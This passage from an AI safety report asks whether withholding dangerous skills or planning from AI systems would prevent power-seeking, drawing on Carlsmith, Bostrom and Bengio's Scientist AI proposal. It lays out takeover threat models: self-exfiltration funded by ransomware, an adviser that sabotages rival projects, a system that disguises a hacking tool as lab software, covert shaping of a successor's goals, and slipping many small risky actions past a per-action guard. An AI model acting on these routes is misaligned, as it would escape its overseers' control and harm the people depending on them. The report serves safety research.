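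To get that far, the system would need more than scientific knowledge. It would have to design a weapon or find an existing design, obtain materials, produce the weapon, check that it works and be able to use it. The attempt is most likely to fail at the physical work. Shevlane and colleagues include both a model that assembles a biological weapon with human help and one that gives somebody else usable instructions. For a system acting on its own initiative, each helper might ask questions or call the police. Laboratories, suppliers and shipping firms give the authorities more chances to notice.

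How much skill is dangerous also depends on how good the world's defences are, as Sotala observes about biological warfare. A country that detects outbreaks and produces vaccines quickly raises the level of ability that would pose a major risk, without changing any AI system.

Tests of this skill mostly cover the first part of the route. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used benchmark, tests a model's hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which criticises current controls on AI weapons technology, objects that the benchmark mainly measures knowledge and not whether a model can carry out a procedure. The difference is large in laboratory work, where people with excellent textbooks still fail for reasons that no textbook mentions. A high score therefore shows that missing knowledge will not stop the system, but not whether it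 can complete the remaining steps.

*The LLM Mirage* proposes judging what models produce by its likely effects and by whether anyone could make it. It also calls for testing models that run on ordinary hardware, because the skill may not be confined to the largest systems. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about specialised biology models, calling them a massive risk if they advance. If that is right, a developer could remove the skill from a general-purpose chatbot and find that a narrow scientific tool is better at it.

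The experts disagree about how urgent the danger is. One describes models capable of cyber operations, bioengineering or strategic manipulation as a low-probability, high-impact risk, while another holds that dangerous capabilities are already causing severe harm. These judgements cover several skills at once, so they provide little evidence about weapons in particular.

Removing weapons-relevant science from AI systems is easier to justify as a safeguard against misuse than as one against power-seeking. A terrorist group already has the ability to do physical work, a place to do it and a goal that destruction would serve. A misaligned system has to acquire the physical ability and the place, and for most goals money or computing power would be more useful to it than a weapon.

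### Engineering

Engineering appears on Carlsmith's list and, as technology research, on Bostrom's, but not on the other two. A system could gain power by inventing something that people want or fear, such as a better computer chip, a faster way of manufacturing or a new kind of drone, and then using or selling it. Carlsmith calls advanced technology a clear route to power. He singles out general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories, because a system that controlled them could build a much wider range of things.

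A system working in secret would probably fail to get its invention built, because new machines need prototypes, parts and people to install them. It could avoid much of this problem by working openly, designing products for a company that wants them and would supply the factory. The system would gain power this way only if it also gained influence over the company or hid something in the design that it could use later.

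Carlsmith notes that a system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, largely by providing valuable goods and services. Bostrom's sixth superpower, economic productivity, is the same ability. A restriction aimed at criminal behaviour would miss this, and people might not object until they wanted to take some of the power back.

Software engineering doesn't require a factory, so it avoids the weakest step. It also contributes to most of the other skills on the list. Grey and Segerie note that a system that gets better at coding might write code to copy itself. The same ability helps it find flaws in other people's programs and run experiments on AI models.

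Measurements of software skill vary widely with the set-up. Riegler and colleagues cite results on 89 tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. The same model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the surrounding software. A developer could therefore judge it mediocre or capable enough to restrict, depending on which figure they read. Most tests of engineering ability concern software because a computer can easily check the answers. Good performance on them is weak evidence of skill with bridges, engines or chip factories, where a design may look right for months before it fails.

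### Strategy

A good strategist who has no money, followers or authority cannot do much. Strategy makes other resources more effective, so the power it confers depends on what the system already controls. Sotala gives the extreme example of someone with authority over a nuclear arsenal, who could start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

He also describes how a strategist might be given resources without having to seize them. A company could put an AI system in charge of its business because competitors have done so, or because the system earns more than human managers. Even if the system is officially only an adviser, managers will hesitate to risk their jobs by ignoring advice that has never been wrong. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google lets a strategic AI adviser guide its decisions and grows more powerful. The adviser pushes the company towards increasingly questionable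 actions and writes code that quietly sabotages rival AI projects, until nobody can stop the company.

The weakest step in this route is probably that the advice must stay good, and people must keep following it, for a long time. A manager can ignore advice at any time, and competitors, voters and regulators respond to what a company does. Even excellent strategies fail because of events nobody could have predicted. However, an adviser with a faulty goal may succeed without everyone's obedience, by giving good advice on most questions and misleading people on the few that affect its own position.

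Some writers think strategy is the skill to watch above all others. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a focus on "strategically superhuman" agents, which act strategically in the real world better than the best groups of people. This is a higher bar than Carlsmith's comparison with the best humans. The essay also emphasises that strategy involves several abilities, including predicting how people and groups will behave, and social skills such as persuasion and manipulation. Successful chief executives, military officers and statesmen have strategic skill now, but a talented general may still be a hopeless politician.

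If that is right, a developer could remove a model's skill at strategy only by weakening its understanding of people and institutions, because strategy is not a separate subject that can be filtered out of the training data. Nearly every customer relies on that understanding.

The evidence about current systems is thin, especially for political and military strategy. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs would be a sign of political skill. Forecasting is reasonable to test because predictions can eventually be checked against events. But a high score wouldn't show that a system knows how to change events, as a strategist must.

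Researchers have put language models into simulated military crises. According to *The LLM Mirage*, some of these simulations measure how well models comply with the laws of war, but they don't provide a test that others could repeat. Measuring compliance also doesn't show whether a model can win. Even a model that does well in a simulation may do so by exploiting the simulation's rules in ways that no real army could. Better tests may help less here than in other areas, because nobody can run the same war or election a hundred times to see how often a strategy works.

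A poor strategist may also be dangerous. Sotala considers a world with several AI systems, each of which could take over if it had enough time to prepare. A system that waits may lose to a rival, so if it puts its chance of success at 10% today and 2% next year, and expects little from cooperation, it has a reason to act today even though it will probably fail. Sotala imagines many such attempts, some of which do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Removing enough skill to make success unlikely would not prevent these attempts, but removing the skills that make failed attempts destructive would limit the harm.

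### AI research

AI research is unusual because a system that is good at it can use it to gain other skills. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of a system that uses it to build social skills it lacks. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers make a system that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself and eventually does most of that work. Its intelligence then grows rapidly, and it develops whichever superpowers it was missing. Such a system might therefore regain hacking skills that its developer had removed.

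To do this, the system would need ideas for a better model, the ability to write the code and run experiments, enough computing power to train the new model, and a way to ensure that it served the original system's goals. Computing power is the obvious obstacle. Carlsmith observes that if training the original system took enormous resources, training an improved one could take even more. Some experiments may also depend on slow feedback from the real world, which the system couldn't replace with reasoning alone.

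A system that works for an AI company already has some of this. Its employer supplies the computers and wants the experiments to run, so the obstacle that would stop an escaped system may hardly slow this one down. The difficult part is then to influence the next model's goals without the company noticing. If the system does honest research, it makes its employer more powerful and gains nothing for itself, like the drug company's system in the previous section.

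Greater intelligence may also bring less power than expected. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom likens the difference between a supercomputer and a human to that between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but does not rule over mice. He adds that much of the growth in brain size that preceded modern humans brought no spectacular increase in power. His objection makes the outcome of self-improvement harder to predict, but it is less reassuring if the system's new skills are hacking and persuasion.

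*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes two risks that arise when AI systems can do most AI research. Governments might not recognise new dangers, such as those from weapons or cyberattacks, in time to respond. A stolen model, or one that had copied itself out of its developer's computers, could also go on improving itself or other systems. The paper treats the point at which AI agents develop strong research skills as a natural deadline for having safety and security measures in place.

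The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how well models released since 2023 perform simplified AI research tasks. Simplifying the tasks makes the tests affordable and the results comparable, but it leaves out much of what makes research hard, such as deciding which question is worth a month of computing time. A model that fails these tasks is unlikely to automate real research, but passing them doesn't show that it could.

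It is also hard to separate a model's contribution from that of the people working with it. Even if the model wrote all the code, a person who chose the problem, rejected the bad ideas and noticed the mistake in the results may have supplied the skill that mattered. Measuring how much work a model does can therefore be a poor way to estimate what it could achieve alone, which is what matters for power-seeking. The amount of work may matter more for the speed of AI progress.

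### Self-replication

Only Shevlane and colleagues list self-replication separately, calling it self-proliferation. Their definition includes escaping the environment in which a developer runs the model, either by exploiting a software flaw or by winning over an engineer. The system then has to copy out its own code and parameters, earn money, rent computers with it and run more AI systems on them, all without attracting attention. They suggest it could earn money through online piecework or ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

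Carlsmith's list has no entry for self-copying, probably because it already includes the skills involved. A system that copies itself gains no new resource except the copies. Self-copying confers power mainly because a system that has spread is hard to get rid of, as in Carlsmith's earlier example.

Self-replication is most likely to fail for lack of money and computers. Each copy has to pay for its own hardware or keep using someone else's without being caught. If a copy costs $100 a day to run and earns $80, the system will eventually run out of money, even if it can copy its files easily. It also has to compete for paid tasks with legitimate AI systems, which don't need to hide and whose owners may charge very little.

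Small differences in the rates of copying and detection can determine whether an AI's copies multiply or dwindle. Suppose that every two copies start one new copy a week on average, and that defenders then shut down 30% of all copies. The number multiplies by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 each week, so 1,000 copies would become more than 12,000 in a year. If defenders shut down 40% instead, the number multiplies by 0.9 each week, and only about four of the 1,000 would be left after a year. In this example, better detection achieves the same result as removing the AI's ability to copy itself, but only if somebody is looking for the copies and has the authority to shut them down.

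AISI also tests self-replication, or "autonomously replicating across compute". These tests are simplified too, and AISI's report presents them alongside tests of "precursors", the skills a system would need before it could do something hazardous. Testing the parts separately helps to show which ones models can already do, but not whether a model could do them in sequence, for weeks, against people trying to stop it. An average across tasks can also mislead, because a system that does nine of ten parts perfectly but cannot do the tenth would have a high average and still be unable to replicate.

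Someone else may supply that tenth part. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest situations to combine several dangerous capabilities, and they point out that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply what a model lacks. For example, a thief could do the hardest part of an escape by stealing the model's parameters. The developer of an open-weight model has already done that part by publishing them, and anyone who wants to run a copy can provide the computer. How likely one model is to have the whole combination itself depends on how closely these skills improve together.

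## Can a system be strong in one powerful skill and weak in the others?

If a system can have one dangerous skill without the others, a developer could build a specialised system, which is highly competent in one field and weak outside it. Specialisation is a form of removal, because the model never learns the other skills. A general model that a company sells only as a biology assistant is not specialised in this sense, because it still has the other skills and the company has only suppressed or gated them.

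### The cancer researcher

Carlsmith points out that developers could automate many tasks by building a different system for each one. They would not need the single system, able to do or learn to do almost anything, that people often picture when they discuss AI risk. His example is a system skilled at a specific kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. He thinks it would be about as useful for curing cancer as a system with all those skills, and much less dangerous.

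He assumes that this system still makes plans and understands what power would do for it, so it lacks only the means to gain power. Suppose that a plan requires hacking into a laboratory, winning over a technician and designing a pathogen, and that a system has an even chance of managing each step. The plan works one time in eight. If the developer keeps the system's hacking skill so low that it manages that step only one time in twenty, the plan works one time in eighty.

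Specialisation reduces the risk less when a single skill is enough to gain power. If a system could get the computing power it wants by hacking, persuasion or trading, and each method has an independent 10% chance of working, its overall chance is about 27%. A system with only one of these skills still has a 10% chance. Carlsmith warns that specialised systems can be very dangerous for this reason. One that is skilled in science could design a new virus, and one that is skilled at social manipulation could change the result of an election.

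The warning applies to his own example, because scientific research is on his list of skills that confer power. Some cancer treatments already use modified viruses, and a system that knows enough to design them may also know a good deal about designing harmful ones. Leaving out hacking and persuasion would make it harder for the system to get a virus made and released, but it would still have the scientific knowledge.

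Carlsmith also gives commercial reasons to expect specialised systems. Designers can tune a specialised system more closely to its job. A phone's camera and torch, for example, are worse than the best standalone ones. Human economies reward division of labour, and developers can probably shape an AI system for a task far more thoroughly than an employer can shape a person.

People still carry the phone, because one device is easier to make and keep than five. Employers value chief executives, generals and personal assistants for their broad competence. A factory that owns only specialised robots may have to replace them when it changes its product. And someone with separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel has to coordinate them.

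Training methods may also push AI systems towards generality. GPT-3, an early large language model, first learned to predict text of every kind, and developers then trained it further for particular jobs such as coding. Some tasks, such as designing a railway system or running a company, offer too few examples to learn from directly, so a system may need to learn many other things first. Carlsmith suggests that the most efficient way to automate many jobs may be to build general agents that learn new tasks quickly, and that some of these agents could later become quite specialised. But a specialised product made this way may keep much of what it learned earlier, including skills that its users never see.

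### What a general factor does and does not show

How easily a developer can avoid first training a general system depends partly on how closely skills are linked. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI by comparing models' scores across benchmarks.

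They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This sum is called the first component. If it captures nearly all the variation, one number per model is enough to reconstruct nearly all the scores. Here are some invented scores for five models:

| Model | Coding | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
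| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 10 |

Among models A to D, the two scores are perfectly correlated (r = 1), so the first component captures all the variation. Adding model E, whose developer excluded hacking from its training, lowers r to 0.47. For two tests put on the same scale, the first component captures (1 + r)/2 of the variation, so its share falls to about 74%. The share would be 50% for two unrelated tests and 20% for five, so it means little unless we know how many tests there were.

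The original 100% was correct, but it came from four models whose developers had taught them both skills, so it was not evidence that model E would be impossible to build. It also did not explain why those four models' scores rose together. Coding and hacking may depend on one underlying ability, or each developer may have spent twice as much on both.

Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity for a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a general factor that summarises test results from one that causes them. Some psychologists accept that a general factor summarises the results but deny that it causes them. One reason is that different tests may draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

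### What the benchmark studies found

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), an early study of this kind, found a strong factor in the scores of 77 openly available models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

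Ruan and colleagues then related these components to the computing power used in training. For a model m in a family f, meaning a series of models built in the same way at different sizes, they propose

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

Here S_m is a short list of the model's abilities, one for each component, and C_m is the amount of computation used to train it. The family's constants, θ_f and ν_f, are also lists with one entry for each ability. Within each family, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation, so bigger models trained in the same way generally scored higher on all the tests. But since θ_f has a separate entry for each ability, the equation allows a family trained mainly on code to gain more in programming than in general ability.

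Ruan and colleagues' predictions are a greater problem for anyone who hopes to build a specialised system. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a much more complex skill than the ones their simple tests measured. Programming ability mattered most. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), such predictions are more accurate than ones based on a model's size or training computation. If ordinary test scores predict a complex skill this well, a developer who raises the scores will probably also improve the complex skill, even without wanting to.

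Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at newer and more varied tests. The first component captures about half the variation in scores. Nearly all the remaining components are about as small as random data would produce, so the other half need not reflect specialisation. The possible exception is the second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest. Models that score high on it are good at operating a computer and carrying out long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics.

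Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for such results. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only improve that ability. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and the skills rise together because customers want all of them. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, since they would need less of that data if improving one skill improved all the others.

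If the link between skills is deep, nobody could build Carlsmith's AI cancer researcher without also building a good hacker. If the link is contingent, a developer would save money by leaving hacking out, and the main obstacle to restriction would be customers who want it.

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which complicates all of these studies. Krakauer found that the first component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, but 77% after he removed the steady improvement over time. So a strong factor remains when each model is compared with what was normal for its release date. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

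Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised despite the general factor. On a set of four tests, the first component's share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. But the later figure rests on only four models, and he acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

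He also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that 7 of the 10 correlations between the five tests turn negative. This is partly an effect of the subtraction. When five tests count about equally towards the general factor, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their general level also tended to be good at graduate-level science, while models unusually good at school arithmetic tended to be good at coding but worse at the science.

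Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. Ruan and colleagues cite one earlier analysis that found a single factor and another that found three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that aren't diverse enough. Tests that mostly cover school subjects, for example, reveal little about skills that schools don't teach.

Models also depart from the general factor by much less than Carlsmith's example would require. If a factor explains 90% of the variation on a test, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, most models will score within about 6 points of what their general level predicts. The cancer researcher would have to be more like model E, which scores 60 points lower at hacking than the pattern among the other four suggests.

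### Do dangerous skills come with the useful ones?

The five tests in Krakauer's main analysis don't measure hacking, persuasion or military strategy, and neither do the dozen tests that count most in Epoch AI's first component. The evidence that dangerous skills rise with useful ones therefore has to come from other sources.

AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. That length has been doubling at close to the rate that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found for software tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models from 2026, were well above the earlier trends, and AISI is not sure whether they are the start of a faster one.

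There is good reason to expect hacking skill to come with programming skill, although two skills could also grow at the same rate just because developers train both. To break into a network, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves in unusual cases, write its own programs, and keep going after many failures. Customers who use a model to find and fix bugs pay for all of these abilities.

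Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, expect something similar of dangerous skills in general. They ask how the United States could reassure rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival. One option is to guarantee that American systems lack certain capabilities, such as designing "wonder weapons" or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. They think these capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to actively remove or suppress them.

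Some powerful skills are probably easier to leave out of a system than others. An AI cancer researcher needs to write software to analyse its data, so it would pick up much of what a hacker knows. It has little need for military strategy or investing, so a developer might leave those out without much trouble. Persuasion seems to fall in between, because the system needs to understand what people find convincing to explain its findings to doctors, but it doesn't need practice at manipulating them.

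### Narrow systems and uneven ones

Some existing systems show that complete separation is possible. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go, and Epoch AI remarks that it made no sense to ask it to do anything else. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, cannot write an email or break into a mail server. Such systems learn from games or biological data rather than a large collection of human writing, so they cannot pick up hacking or persuasion from their training.

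However, neither of them does the job that Carlsmith describes. AlphaFold answers one kind of question, and people decide which proteins to ask about and what to do with the answers. A system that ran a cancer research programme would have to choose problems, read the literature, design experiments and notice when a surprising result was a mistake. To investigate why a drug stops working, it might need chemistry, statistics and programming, and might have to convince a hospital to share its records. The more of this work it does without human help, the less specialised it can be.

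So a specialised system would probably be less useful for curing cancer than a general one. It might be about as useful if human scientists did everything else, as they do with AlphaFold. It would be much less useful to a company that wanted to replace the scientists.

Language models have also become more general over time. Specialised models used to dominate tasks such as translating or classifying text. Then, as Epoch AI recalls, models that had simply learned to predict large amounts of web text began to beat them. Specialised products, such as tools for programmers, still exist, but most leading developers now try to build models that do everything.

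Their models remain uneven, as the Claude pattern suggests, but this is not very reassuring. These studies compare models with one another, whereas Carlsmith's threshold compares a system with the best humans. A model could be much weaker at hacking than at coding and still hack better than any person. If all its skills keep improving, a weak skill may only reach the threshold later. If a model's hacking were a year behind its coding, defenders would have a useful extra year, but Carlsmith's example requires a lasting weakness.

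### Research can replace a missing skill

A developer might build a system that is excellent at research but cannot hack. Patell and Guest argue that restrictions of this kind have a gap, because a system without any clearly threatening capability could still contribute to research in general, and the results might be threatening. A government could use a new weapon or material without further help from the AI system that invented it. To close the gap, a developer would also have to restrict what the system helps to invent, which could rule out a lot of beneficial science.

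They are writing about governments, which would own the inventions. A misaligned system usually would not, so for it the objection applies most strongly to inventions it can use where it is, especially software. The cancer researcher might be unable to find a flaw in a program by reading it, but able to design a tool that tries millions of inputs and records which ones crash it. It could present the tool as a way to check the laboratory's own software.

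Building a hacking tool would take the system longer than hacking directly, and it would leave traces, because the system would have to write the tool, test it and use computing time that somebody might ask about. Removing the hacking skill may therefore still be worthwhile even if the system can replace it through research, since overseers would have more time and more signs to notice. How much this helps depends on how broad the system's research ability is. A general research agent might invent a hacking tool in an afternoon, but AlphaFold could not invent one at all, because it only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

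A system that helps develop AI could also give its successor the missing skill. To prevent this, Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system would help build the next one only if the next one kept the same restriction and the same rule. They expect this to be extremely hard to achieve. Even if each generation had a 90% chance of passing on the rule intact, the rule would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten generations.

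They add that the rule could be dangerous if it worked. People may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a mistake, and a rule that systems preserve forever would get in the way. Someone could also use the same method to make bad principles permanent. The rule has another problem if its purpose is to prevent power-seeking. The first system would be able to build a successor that hacks and would have to choose not to, so the restriction would depend on the system's objectives. Removing a skill was attractive because nobody had to rely on those objectives.

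### Narrow systems can work as one

The missing skills may also come from other systems. Carlsmith notes that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can end up acting like a single general system that pursues its own goals. For example, a drug company might use the cancer researcher alongside three separate systems for ordering supplies, writing to suppliers and hospitals, and testing the company's network for security flaws. Each is weak outside its field, but if a fifth system assigns work to these four, the group can do research, spend money, persuade people and hack.

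The fifth system can be weak at all of these things as long as it can choose which system to query and use the answer. The small model that Riegler and colleagues tested relied on handmade tools in a similar way.

A group of specialized systems is still easier to control than one model with all the same skills. The systems have to send one another messages, which people or other programs can inspect. Systems that different developers trained on different data are also less likely to share a faulty objective than copies of one model. Drexler's 2019 report, which proposes supplying AI as a collection of separate services, relies on this separation. But the systems don't need to share an objective to cause harm together if they do what the coordinator asks. For example, a security tester told to probe any server on a list will probe whichever servers the coordinator puts there.

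The company will also be tempted to connect the systems more closely. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of coordinating specialised systems as a reason to prefer general ones, so a coordinator that removes this difficulty would be useful. The company could stop the coordinator from using the security tester, or require a person to approve each target. Either measure would restrict the group's circumstances rather than its skills, since every skill would still be present in the network.

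## Would it be enough to withhold planning and strategic awareness instead?

In the drug company's network, the four specialists became dangerous when a fifth system began to coordinate them. The fifth system added little besides a plan, so a developer might withhold only planning and leave the other skills in place. A system that could break into any bank but never made its own plans would hack only when somebody asked it to. This would not prevent misuse, but it might prevent power-seeking, which happens without anyone asking for it.

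Carlsmith counts withholding these as another way to control capabilities. His argument applies only to systems that both carry out plans (agentic planning) and understand what power would do for those plans (strategic awareness), so withholding either should be enough. Some researchers would also limit systems to short-term objectives, since power usually takes time to become useful.

### Tools and services

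In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build "tool AI" rather than agents. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. A tool AI would answer much harder questions, such as which drug to test next, in the same way. It would still give people all its advice but would not act on that advice itself.

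Limiting a system to answering questions restricts its circumstances more than its abilities. Carlsmith points out that such a system may still plan what data to examine and which line of reasoning to follow. Its answers also affect the world when people act on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a question-answering system that aims to be as accurate as possible in the long run. One good strategy for that system would be to give answers that make the world more predictable.

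Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes supplying AI as services. One service might translate a contract and another design a circuit, each with a limited task and a fixed budget and deadline. Drexler thinks such services could together do everything people want from a superintelligence, including the research that produces better services. He would withhold only the single agent that pursues open-ended goals of its own across all these fields. Carlsmith observes that many of Drexler's arguments address agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals. Those arguments might not apply to a more modest agent, such as one that plans a company's sales for the coming year, but it could still have a reason to gain power.

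The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that developers should not build systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, for example, and AlphaFold is extremely good at one task but does not act on its own initiative. Aguirre wants governments to enforce this, partly by limiting the computation that anyone may use to train or run a model. Developers could choose which property to withhold, and those who gave up generality would be building the specialised systems described in the previous section.

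### Scientist AI

The most detailed plan for a powerful system without goals is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system, and argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways that worry them. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only state probabilities. They think removing goals should be enough by itself, but because agency comes in degrees, they also limit the system's actions as a second safeguard.

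One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Scientists could use the system to suggest hypotheses and choose experiments. Developers could also use it to check other AI systems' proposed actions and to help design more intelligent systems safely.

This is an attempt at removal, as this report uses the term, because the system would never learn to pursue goals. It would still know a great deal about power and could predict what a dictator or a rogue AI would do next, but it would have no plans in which to use that knowledge.

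An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, so it may also learn to imitate the writers' wishes. Scientist AI's developers would first rewrite the training data to prevent this. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that has called its product safe. The rewritten data would record that the company said this on a certain date, and the system would have to work out separately whether the product is safe. Likewise, a novel in which a robot begs for its life would be treated as evidence about what a novelist wrote.

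The other main safeguard is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects. Suppose developers release several versions of an election forecaster and keep whichever proves most accurate. They may end up with one whose confident forecasts come true partly because they discourage the predicted loser's supporters from voting. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would rule out this kind of selection by comparing versions only on a fixed dataset collected beforehand.

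They also try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Here "dangerous" means that using the predictor, even with a filter on its answers, would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a chosen limit. Their result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among a huge number of randomly generated predictors, grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

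The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor screening a chatbot's replies for damage to users' mental health. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

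Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the errors being independent. A predictor that has failed to learn that flattery can harm people might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If 1% of predictors had this gap, R would be at least 1%. The theorem does not assume independence, but nobody can directly calculate R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

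Their argument also leaves out honest mistakes, misuse, and the safety of any agent built around the predictor. They list the requirements for rewriting the data but do not supply a finished method, and they leave most of the testing to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, calls the work a fundamental shift in developing safe AI. That seems premature because the research LawZero describes does not include a working version.

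An early version may also be less safe than the design. The short-term plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is to adapt an existing language model to look for harmful consequences. Such a model would already have learned from human writing and perhaps from rewards. Only the longer-term plan, which trains a new system from scratch, is meant to avoid both.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

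Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A user could ask it what a successful agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the same thing thousands of times a day. Together, the program and the AI would pursue a goal, even though the AI itself would have none. If a successful agent would acquire more computers, an accurate prediction would include that step.

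Bengio's team proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guard. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch and a predictor that estimates what the patch would do. The guard blocks an action if the predicted risk is too high. It limits which actions the agent can take but leaves its ability to plan intact, so it works only if the agent cannot get around it. The 2025 proposal therefore requires the guard to be at least as capable as the system it monitors.

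A guard that evaluates each action separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose it blocks any action that raises the odds of a disaster by 25% or more, and an agent takes 20 actions that each raise the odds by 20%. The guard allows all of them, but together they raise the odds about 38-fold, which would take a 0.1% risk to nearly 4%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole series of actions. The guard would then have to track actions that may be weeks apart and appear unrelated.

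### Why developers may build planners anyway

There are reasons to expect that many AI systems won't plan. Carlsmith says that translation and protein classification don't seem to require planning. Developers may also prefer systems that don't plan because they are safer, or because a system that plans and understands its situation might deserve moral concern. Still, Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that do plan.

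The main problem with withholding planning is that planning is useful. Someone who wants to sell a new product or run a scientific experiment faces a complicated situation with few chances for trial and error, so it helps to predict what different actions would lead to and choose accordingly. Strategic awareness is useful too, because a system that advises a company or an army needs to recognise the sources of power available to that organisation.

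Carlsmith qualifies this argument by noting that people have often wrongly assumed an AI system would need the same abilities a person uses for a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, drive with very little understanding of the world beyond the road. He says he would find it substantially comforting if systems that plan turned out to have no special advantage.

Available training methods may also favour planners. If the cheapest way to automate many jobs is to adapt one general agent, as Carlsmith suggests, that agent may well be a planner. In his analogy, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, people have an incentive to use it even though nobody wants a table that burns. He adds that training on large amounts of internet text is unlikely to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation.

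His remaining reason is that planning might develop without anyone intending it. A system that learns to predict text well enough might begin to plan internally, and its designers might not be able to tell. It might also infer strategically important facts that they had tried to keep from it. Researchers at LawZero have some evidence that bears on this. They either switched off parts of several language models' internal activity at a particular sentence or added random noise to that activity, then asked the models which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy.

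Developers sometimes switch off parts of a model in this way during training, so the researchers discuss the possibility that a model could recognise from its own activity that it is in training, whatever text it is given. The experiment doesn't show that a model would do this unprompted or use the knowledge in a plan. But it suggests that removing every mention of AI training from the data might not keep a model ignorant of its situation.

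In response to the worry about unintended planning, Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method gives a predictor no incentive to develop goals. They concede that a hidden planner could exist in parts of the system that the system cannot put into words. They expect coordinated errors from such a planner to be rare, but this again depends on R and C being small.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools because people mostly want results, and advice is a substitute for them. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen says that we would rather be at our destination without driving than get good directions from Google Maps. He also thinks agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and which calculations are worth making.

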